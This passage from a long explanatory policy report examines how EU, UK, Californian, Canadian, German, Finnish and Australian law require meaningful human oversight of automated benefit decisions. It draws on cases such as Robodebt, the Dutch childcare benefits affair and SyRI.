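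Earlier drafts suggested that Article 22 would stay unchanged. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise appeared to have dropped the Commission's proposed change. In June, the Council presidency listed the simplifications in its fourth compromise, and the list, published in Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), didn't include automated decisions. But the member states kept negotiating until October and amended the GDPR part again, so we can't tell from these drafts what the agreed text does to Article 22.

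The European Parliament has no position yet. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can't negotiate a final text with the Council until it does. The current Article 22 applies until the two agree on a final text and it takes effect.

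## The EU AI Act: what providers and public bodies must do about oversight

An agency's decisions may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a court accepts a clerk clicking "confirm" every 48 seconds as human involvement. Adding a clerk doesn't take the agency's system out of the AI Act's high-risk category, however, because that category depends on the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. An agency can still avoid the Act's oversight duties in other ways, most simply by using software that isn't AI.

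### Fixed rules and learned rules

The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude programs that make predictions using a basic statistical rule, such as taking an average.

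Robodebt's software averaged people's income using a rule that officials had chosen, so it did not infer anything in the Act's sense. An EU agency could run the same program and the Act would not require human oversight. Only the GDPR and national law would restrict it.

Toeslagen's risk classification model clearly qualifies as AI because it learned each indicator's weight from thousands of past applications and adjusted the weights as officials reviewed more files. If Toeslagen had built the model itself and ran it today, it would probably be both provider and deployer.

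SyRI is harder to classify because the Dutch government withheld the model. If officials chose the indicators and the points, SyRI was probably outside the Act's definition of an AI system, but if software derived them from data, it was inside. Even full disclosure might not settle the question, because the Act also covers systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, and a long enough list of rules can resemble such a system. Poland's tool for sorting unemployed people added up points for 24 answers, which seems to be fixed arithmetic.

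Laux and Ruschemeier think that SCHUFA's credit scoring is unlikely to be an AI system under the AI Act, although the Court of Justice held that its scores can be automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If so, a score can count as a decision under the GDPR without being subject to any oversight duty under the AI Act.

The narrow definition does have a rationale. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, the high-risk requirements address problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. People can read a fixed rule and see whether it is right, but that did not prevent Robodebt. In-house lawyers saw what was wrong with its rule in 2014, and the department used it anyway.

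### The benefits category and its exemption

If a system is AI, the next test is its purpose. The high-risk category for public benefits includes systems that evaluate eligibility. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that it also includes systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A machine-learning model used to find overpayments to recover would therefore fall into this category.

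The European Commission's *Article 6* page contains an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
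- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Suppose the benefits agency buys an AI tool that reads payslips and fills in each claimant's monthly income. The provider could call this a preparatory task, since the tool seems only to save typing. But if the tool enters the woman's whole payment as March income, the case handler starts from the wrong figure, and that error determines the outcome of her claim.

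The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Estimating someone's chance of fraud is profiling, so Toeslagen couldn't have used the exemption for its model. This limit matters a great deal for benefits because the systems in the Dutch and Swedish scandals mostly existed to rank people.

For tools that don't profile anyone, the provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept these duties. Article 6 gives claimants no right to see the assessment.

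Laux and Ruschemeier object to the condition that depends on "proper human review", because the Act doesn't specify what the reviewer must do or how anyone would verify the review. Automation bias could give a supporting tool more influence than its provider intended, but the duty to address that bias doesn't apply if the provider has classified the tool as exempt. They suggest requiring providers to check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

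### Article 14, clause by clause

In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, Article 14 first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. A screen that shows a case handler only "not eligible" would be hard to defend under this clause.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. At Toeslagen, a screening team took scores meant for selecting applications and attached them to its assessments of possible group fraud. A provider should expect staff who have access to a risk score to use it for other purposes too.

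The third paragraph requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the software, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might hide the system's recommendation until the case handler has recorded his own view, or instruct the agency to phone the employer whenever a claimant with irregular shifts reports an unusually large payment. If the provider overlooks the possibility of late wages, this paragraph doesn't require the agency to identify it.

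The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do.

| Ability | What it could mean for the woman's claim |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it goes by payment dates, and notice a run of refusals among shift workers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that seeing "not eligible" first may sway the decision |
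| Interpret the output correctly | See that the refusal depends on one payment in March |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the claim |
| Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe halt | Stop further refusals until someone corrects how it counts late wages |

The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to correct any particular share of errors. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment corrected 18.5 percent of wrong suggestions, and an agency whose officials did no better would not miss any target in the article. Providers must document how accurate their systems are, including for specific groups, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, but Article 14 requires no such figure for the people who check the results.

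A court might still look at results, because the first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier read this as the legal standard, which a provider would fail to meet if it never assessed whether its measures work. A provider would probably answer that "enabled" only requires it to supply a working override button and a manual that explains when to use it.

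Article 14 also doesn't require a person to look at every result. A system could refuse claims by itself while two specialists watch the overall figures and stop it if something looks wrong. The duty applies to whoever the agency assigns to oversight, and they needn't be the officials who handle the files. Toeslagen could have assigned the specialists who ran its model. They would have needed to understand the scores, but the officials who opened parents' files could still have had no idea why the model had picked those files.

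### Why only some systems need two people

The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which compares, for instance, a face on camera with a database of faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint scan at a benefits counter.

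The preamble justifies the two-person check by the serious consequences of a wrong match, which could lead police to detain the wrong person. A wrongly refused benefit can also be serious, so severity alone doesn't explain why the rule covers only biometric matches. These matches suit a second check unusually well, because two people can each compare the same pair of photographs and reach their own view. By contrast, if a payroll total for March is wrong, two officials who look at it would both confirm the mistake.

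Even for biometric identification, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for two checks in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

### What a benefits agency must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

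This wording covers much of what a reviewer needs, but it doesn't mention time. A lawyer could argue that a counsellor with four minutes per interview lacks the necessary support. The agency could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The article also doesn't address whether reviewers have an incentive to question the system, so an agency could train its staff, authorise them to override results, and still reward them for the number of files they close.

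The 2026 amendment relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development. The training requirement for people assigned to oversight remains.

Some of the agency's other duties don't concern the reviewer. Where the agency controls the system's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This rule would be useful against a machine-learning version of Robodebt, since an annual wage total is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

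The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Colleen Taylor could only write to the head of her department about Robodebt. If a similar email concerned a high-risk AI system under the Act, the department could be legally required to act on it, though senior officials would still judge whether it gave them sufficient reason.

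A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident if a malfunction or incident involving the system leads to it, and the deployer must report it immediately. An agency that discovered its model was unlawfully discriminating by nationality would therefore have to report the discrimination even if it removed the indicator.

Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Many parents in the childcare affair would have benefited from knowing that a model was involved in their case. But the woman would not have learned from a letter saying "we use AI to help assess claims" that the agency had counted January's wages in March.

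### Assessing the system before using it

Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess how the system may affect fundamental rights. Article 27 requires the assessment to describe how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the risks to them. The assessment must also describe how the body will implement human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something in it changes.

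An assessment like this could have raised useful questions about the childcare model, because someone would have had to write down that it affected single parents on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. But the assessment has to describe human oversight, not test it. Poland's labour ministry could have truthfully written that counsellors could change any category, that they had to justify each change, and that the software recorded it. This might have reassured a reader who didn't know how rarely counsellors changed a category.

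In similar cases, an agency can reuse an earlier fundamental rights assessment, including one by the provider. It can also refer to its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) welcomes that this year's amendment keeps the fundamental rights assessment, but warns that such cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows it to data protection. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is sensible, but benefits officials who copy most of their answers from a form about data could easily miss harder questions, such as whether a family can manage six weeks without money.

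### The right to an explanation

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies even if a person made the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the listed areas, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the affected person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

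This helps the woman if an official decides her claim on the system's recommendation, since the agency can't refuse to explain on the ground that a person made the decision. The agency might still tell her only that the system calculated her March income, an official reviewed the figure, and it exceeded the limit. The explanation the GDPR requires for a solely automated decision should reveal the problem with the dates. A court could read "clear and meaningful" in the AI Act just as broadly, but the text doesn't explicitly require this.

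The childcare model shows another weakness. If an official who didn't know the risk score stopped a parent's benefit because a document was missing, Toeslagen could argue that the decision wasn't based on the model's output. The parent would have to show that selecting her file was itself a decision with significant effects.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc expects its practical impact to be limited because it remains "in the shadow of" the GDPR's equivalent. That may be true for fully automated decisions, but the new right could matter more to people whose cases an official handles.

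### When both laws apply

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts a type of decision, while the AI Act regulates the system and how the agency staffs it. The AI Act doesn't prohibit an agency from deciding benefit claims without a person, but an agency that fully automates its refusals with a learned model must comply with both laws.

An agency that adds well-trained reviewers may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in force, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an agency can meet the Act's oversight duties while its decisions still count as automated. Case handlers who know the system's limits and have full authority to reject its scores could satisfy Article 26 of the Act. But if they rely on the scores too heavily, a court may treat the scores as the decisions, as in SCHUFA.

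Good oversight can also help an agency comply with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a joint opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22. For this to work, officials have to influence the decisions in practice.

### Dates for new and existing systems

Articles 14, 26 and 27 will apply to benefit systems and others in the listed areas from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

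If an agency's benefits system was in service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only when its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

Under the amendment's preamble, this grace period applies to a type and model of system, so one early installation can cover later copies. For example, a software company might lawfully install its benefits system in one city in November 2027. Another city could then start using the same system in 2029 and, if the design hadn't changed, wait until August 2030 to comply. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to make that first installation.

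If a system keeps learning, it is unclear whether new weights count as a significant change of design. Toeslagen's model, for example, recalculated its weights from newly reviewed files. An agency could reasonably say that the design stayed the same, but a claimant whose score had doubled might disagree.

The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendment postponed only the sections on high-risk classification, requirements and duties, which don't include Article 86. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so people will struggle to use it before the classification rules apply. The grace period for older systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so agencies may argue that people assessed by those systems also have to wait.

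### Standards and guidance that are still missing

Article 14 leaves most of the practical detail to technical standards, which could specify, for example, what an overseer's screen has to show. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

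The EU had not yet published the harmonised standards when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in July 2025. A year later, the amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in the standards, the guidance and the appointment of national authorities. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have supporting measures ready in good time.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on complying with the duties was to follow. The classification guidelines had been due by 2 February, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that it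 wasn't clear when the Commission would finalise them.

A benefits agency that buys a system now must therefore guess what "necessary support" will mean. It could write its own requirements into the contract, but a small municipality may not have anyone who knows what to ask for.

### Awareness as a legal duty

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. They argue that this places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two that should have it, because the bias arises in the deployer's office, where workload and tiredness contribute to it. A provider can redesign the interface but can't reduce a case handler's workload. They would therefore read Article 26 as requiring deployers to address the causes within their control.

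They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement only to warn officials about automation bias. Officials could read in the manual that people tend to trust computers too much and still be just as likely to accept a wrong result. The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment gives this concern some support. A lighter caseload might help more, but it wouldn't necessarily make officials more aware of automation bias, which is what the Act requires.

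A breach would be difficult to prove because awareness is a state of mind that can't be inferred from one wrong decision. A case handler who confirms the decision to refuse the woman may have trusted the computer too much, or may have had no information except the payroll total. Recreating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts in psychology, who could examine what overseers were told about the bias and how quickly they decided.

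Fairness makes proof harder still, because people may disagree about what the unbiased result would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring. A provider promises that its system will select every group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women:

(3 ÷ 10) ÷ (4 ÷ 10) = 75%

The result misses the provider's threshold, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably decide that the process was fair. The provider's threshold also does not bind the overseer, because Article 14 concerns fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judgment than on statistics.

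A benefits official may not see how often a model selects people from each group. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, even a careful reading of a single file could not have shown that the model selected so many people without Dutch nationality. Someone had to compare the groups, and an agency that assigns oversight only to individual case handlers may have no one to make that comparison.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would cover biases other than automation bias, including the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand anything so costly. A checklist verified by psychologists would be a cheaper alternative.

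The Act's flexible wording makes sense because the same article has to work for border control, exam grading and unemployment benefit, where overseers have different amounts of time and different ways to check a result. A legal requirement to catch a set share of errors could also backfire, because an agency could meet it by having its reviewers reject more results, including correct ones.

Flexible wording can also allow oversight practices to change as research develops. If the Act had required an explanation with every result to reduce automation bias, agencies would now have to provide one even where it made officials trust the system more. But until standards and guidance specify what "effectively" and "appropriate" require, providers and agencies will largely decide for themselves, and they are the ones who pay for any extra oversight.

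### The scandals under the Act

The table matches the main failures to the Act's duties, as if those duties had already applied in full.

| Failure | Closest duty | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaged annual income | None | Fixed arithmetic is outside the Act |
| Robodebt's managers ignored warnings | Suspend a system that may endanger rights | The duty covers only high-risk AI, and managers judge the warning |
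| Childcare officials didn't know why the model chose a file | Enable overseers to interpret the output | The agency can assign oversight to someone else |
| Nationality raised childcare risk scores | Assess the impact on rights; report serious incidents | The agency carries out its own assessment |
| Toeslagen reclaimed whole benefits over small shortfalls | None specific to this | The rule came from the benefits law as officials and judges read it |
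| People didn't know about their SyRI reports | Tell people about the system; register its use | SyRI may not have been AI, and the ministry could deny that a report assisted a decision |
| Polish counsellors had about five minutes | Give overseers the necessary support | No minimum time, and the tool was probably not AI |
| Australian software might not carry out a decision to pause cancellations | Enable overseers to halt the system | The duty wouldn't cover a system of fixed rules |

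Of the systems in the table, the childcare model is the one the Act would most clearly cover. Even if Toeslagen had met every duty under the Act, an official who noticed that the mother had paid €100 too little of her own contribution would still have been expected to reclaim her whole benefit.

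## Drafting rules that nominal review would fail

An agency could train its officials, authorise them to overrule its AI system and give them a working override button, as the AI Act requires, and they might still approve nearly every result. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried more specific rules, some defining what a reviewer must do and others barring the use of computers for decisions that call for judgment. A more demanding approach requires the agency to justify the whole system, including the human review, before using it.

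### Defining the reviewer's job

Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which the UK had inherited from the GDPR, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't set out what the person must know, consider or be able to change. It requires only that anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count.

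The details are in draft guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises it, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the system's output and be able to challenge or override it. This is much more useful to an agency writing a job description, but it is guidance, and a ministerial regulation could displace it.

UK law also reduces what an agency gains from a token reviewer. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. An agency no longer needs a clerk clicking "confirm" to make the automation legal, though the clerk could still free it from providing those safeguards. The legal charity Public Law Project objected to the change while it was a bill. Its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access)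 Bill Public Bill Committee* says that, except where sensitive data is used, the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

Organisations that aren't trying to evade the rules can also misjudge their own reviewers. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026).

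California's privacy regulations are more precise. They apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to "interpret and use the technology's output", reviews and analyses that output along with "any other information that is relevant" to the decision, and has the "authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis.

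The clerk with 48 seconds a case would fail this test, because a reviewer must analyse the result as well as be allowed to change it. In the March example, the dates of the woman's shifts are plainly relevant, but it is less clear whether the case handler would have to phone the employer to get them or could rely on the file. The regulations cover businesses and not public agencies, so a benefits office would have to borrow the wording. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

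Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment" of officials. This includes systems of fixed rules, so the directive would cover software like Robodebt's that the AI Act leaves out. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must also train staff well enough to review, explain and oversee the system.

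The directive clearly specifies who decides but gives much less detail about what that person must examine. Officials at Toeslagen made the final decision on every childcare file they opened, and many of those decisions were terrible. The impact levels also depend partly on how long the harm lasts and how easily it can be reversed. A department might rate a six-week suspension as moderate because it can pay the money back later, even if the recipient can't pay rent in the meantime.

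None of these three definitions gives the reviewer a minimum amount of time.

The wording of an override power can limit which errors staff may correct, as Australia's aged care assessments show. After most of a year, with an Ombudsman's investigation open and the Senate pressing for change, the government agreed to let staff override the assessment program. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), they can do so only where a result is "clearly incorrect". An assessor could presumably override a result that put a client with advanced dementia in the lowest support category, but may have to accept a package that seems a few hours a week too small.

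### Limiting what the computer may decide

Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law or regulation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law allows more than one outcome, such as imposing a fine or giving a warning. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a loosely worded condition is met, as when an examiner decides whether an essay deserves to pass.

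Social benefits fall under Germany's separate social code, not Section 35a. That code has no equivalent ban on automating discretionary decisions, so German law restricts automation less for people on benefits than in much of ordinary administration.

Finland took a different approach in 2023, after its Parliamentary Ombudsman had criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. An agency may automate a case if it has judged beforehand that nothing in it needs individual consideration. If part of a case does need it, the agency may automate the rest once an official has dealt with that part. The system must apply rules that people have written, so a machine-learning model cannot make the decision. Those affected must be able to request a correction free of charge, unless the agency granted their original request.

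Suppose a man applies for a housing grant that officials may award in cases of "special hardship". Under section 35a, a German authority could not fully automate that decision. A Finnish agency could have an official decide whether his situation is a special hardship and let the computer calculate the grant. The Finnish rule probably saves more staff time, but the agency must recognise in advance which cases need a person. An agency that had never thought about late wages would treat the woman's claim as routine.

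Neither country's limit on discretion would have stopped income averaging, because whether someone earned $1,600 in a particular fortnight is a question of fact. Robodebt's mistake was to answer that question with bad evidence, and a law that reserves only judgment for officials lets a computer decide questions of fact. These limits would have been more useful against Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, where the law gave officials discretion but the software cancelled payments anyway.

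The German rule restricts decisions made "entirely" by machine, which leaves the same gap as "solely" in the GDPR. An agency that isn't allowed to automate a discretionary decision could have the computer recommend one and an official sign it.

Australian drafters already receive similar advice. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision. It also tells them to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating anything that involves judgment, such as whether someone "has made reasonable efforts". Parliamentary committees will check whether a system might apply fixed criteria to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case.

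The note also requires the law to name, by position, the person ultimately responsible for automated decisions. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency, and the law treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. A court or committee then has someone to question, but that person may not have looked at any of the decisions. No one person could have reviewed the 20,000 notices a week issued at Robodebt's peak.

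By contrast, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, as introduced, expressly let the agency's chief executive automate actions that involve discretion or an evaluative judgment. The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute said in its submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), that to its knowledge this was unprecedented in Australian law. By 2024, Parliament had already passed 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, adding them one at a time without consistent safeguards.

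Brennan and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a benefit that goes to anyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A computer can check the list as well as a person can, and usually faster. They would generally forbid automating discretion, except where automation clearly and unambiguously benefits the person affected. A computer could then waive a debt under a generous rule, but an official would have to decide any refusal. They also want officials to be able to replace a computer's decision with a better one.

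Parliament passed an amended version on 19 August 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The government presents the automation as modest. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives processing claims and payments as examples. It also describes an amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, which is enough time to warn people but too little to test or change a system.

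Critics said the NDIS Bill 2026 would remove the right of appeal, but Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* (2026) lists human review of automated decisions among the Senate's changes. The effect of that review depends largely on what the reviewer may do. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Chaney (2026) wants external reviewers of high-risk decisions to be able to remake the decision instead of having the program run again.

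### Making the agency justify the system first

Ben Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies, doubts that better wording would fix them. He divides them into three groups: those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that require officials to be free to overrule the algorithm, and those that require human input to be meaningful. All three depend on a suitably placed person catching the algorithm's mistakes, and he finds little evidence that this happens.

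He also argues that such policies can make things worse by making a flawed system seem legitimate. An agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm make decisions may feel comfortable using it if a person signs off on them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The Dutch government relied on analysts' checks in this way when it defended SyRI in court, and it could do so without showing how well the analysts performed.

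Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only if its case was then approved through democratic review.

Suppose a benefits agency plans to have case handlers check every refusal. Under the AI Act's impact assessment, it can describe this plan and send the description to a regulator. Green's proposal would require it to show first that these checks work, for example by testing them on files in which the system has counted late wages in the wrong month. If case handlers corrected only 3 of 20 such files, the agency could no longer present them as the safeguard. It would have to change their work, fix the system or abandon it.

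Democratic approval is a less reliable protection than it sounds. After the Bulgarian fraud, the Dutch parliament unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law despite a warning that it might hurt innocent people. The people most at risk from a benefits system are often unpopular, and elected representatives may approve the system because it is harsh. Evidence can also fail to protect people if officials don't want to hear it. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, most recipients didn't respond, but the department went ahead.

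The proposal also requires evidence for the new system but not for the old one. Unaided officials make mistakes, sometimes many, as caseworkers did in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment. If approval takes two years, people live with those mistakes for two more years. In Grimon and Mills's child protection trial, children in the group with risk scores had fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and a long approval process would have delayed that benefit. An agency could reduce this problem by comparing the new arrangement with its current one instead of demanding perfection, and by running a small trial in which the computer's result can't yet cost anyone money.

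No matter how good the institution's evidence is, it can't show when a particular woman worked her shifts, so an agency would still need officials who can find out.

### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended something like a milder form of Green's institutional oversight. It called for a consistent legal framework for automation, under which agencies would provide a path to review, give plain explanations, and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. It also recommended a body with power to "monitor and audit" automated decision-making, including its technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability. Publishing Robodebt's averaging rule in 2016 would have let any welfare lawyer see the problem without waiting for a client to appeal.

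Both recommendations were only that the government "consider" these steps, and it agreed to do so (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025)). On 20 July 2026, the government released a list of AI safety priorities (Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) gives the date). Under one of them, the Attorney-General would lead work to "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies (Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decisions, noted that the Royal Commission had recommended this three years earlier.

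On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. As a private member's bill, it comes from an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills seldom become law without government support. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to back the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

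The bill combines all three approaches to drafting. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would:

- generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions;
- require a risk assessment before automation;
- require notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected;
- require that people can override high-risk systems;
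- create a public register of systems, and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman powers of review and audit.

It would not itself authorise any automation, so an agency would still need that authority from another law.

Chaney's policy paper covers fixed-rule systems as well as AI, because most government automation, including Robodebt and the aged care program, isn't AI. It would require a person to check high-risk decisions and allow that person to change them. Nearly 85 percent of the 761 people she consulted in her electorate wanted human oversight of all automated decisions, though people who answer an MP's survey on this subject may care about it more than most.

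Her paper suggests that a use could count as high-risk when it significantly affects someone's rights, when it is complex, or when there is "minimal human oversight". The last criterion is sensible, but an agency could try to lower its risk rating by adding a nominal reviewer. To prevent this, the law would have to judge the oversight by the same standard it uses for reviewers elsewhere. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's organisation COTA, asking for "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision, which is closer to what that standard should be.

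### What individual review leaves alone

Carney argues in his 2026 article that Australia has now largely fixed how individuals get wrong decisions corrected, but has neglected harm that affects everyone in a programme. He tests the reforms by imagining a future scheme that is like Robodebt in every way except that it is legal. He asks whether people would find out that it was automated, whether they could get a review, whether one person's successful review would help anyone else, and whether the government would act once the flaw was exposed.

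He finds problems at each step. An Australian privacy amendment due to take effect on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they use automation, but not how the system works. Cabinet documents remain exempt from freedom of information requests because the government rejected the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation to end the exemption. Only about 400 wrong Robodebt debts reached the external tribunal, so correcting every one of them would have left more than 793,000 in place.

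The tribunal's successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal, can refer systemic problems to ministers and heads of departments, and to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. Agencies have three months to report what they did. Carney considers this a real improvement, but nothing guarantees that the agency will fix the problem. The council declined to hold an inquiry into the first issue the tribunal referred. The tribunal also didn't detect the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

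The record isn't all bad. In 2024 a tribunal panel ruled that the government had apparently not assigned a person's earnings to the right fortnights, and officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. Carney contrasts this with Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, where people with irregular pay had a problem much like the woman's in March. The system counted wages when people received them, so their payments swung sharply. Carney says the UK government decided that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

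A good reviewer could help the woman with her claim under any of these regimes. But the next shift worker whose wages are paid late will benefit only if the law requires the reviewer's findings to reach someone who must change the system.

### Matching the wording to the failure

| Failure | Wording that addresses it | Law that uses it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token reviewer takes the decision outside the rule | A decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" is largely left to guidance and ministers |
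| The reviewer sees only the system's answer | The reviewer must analyse "any other information that is relevant" | California's regulations | Covers businesses only; may not require a search for missing facts |
| Software decides alone despite serious consequences | A person makes the final decision at higher impact levels | Canada's directive | The department rates the impact, and the person may still follow the system |
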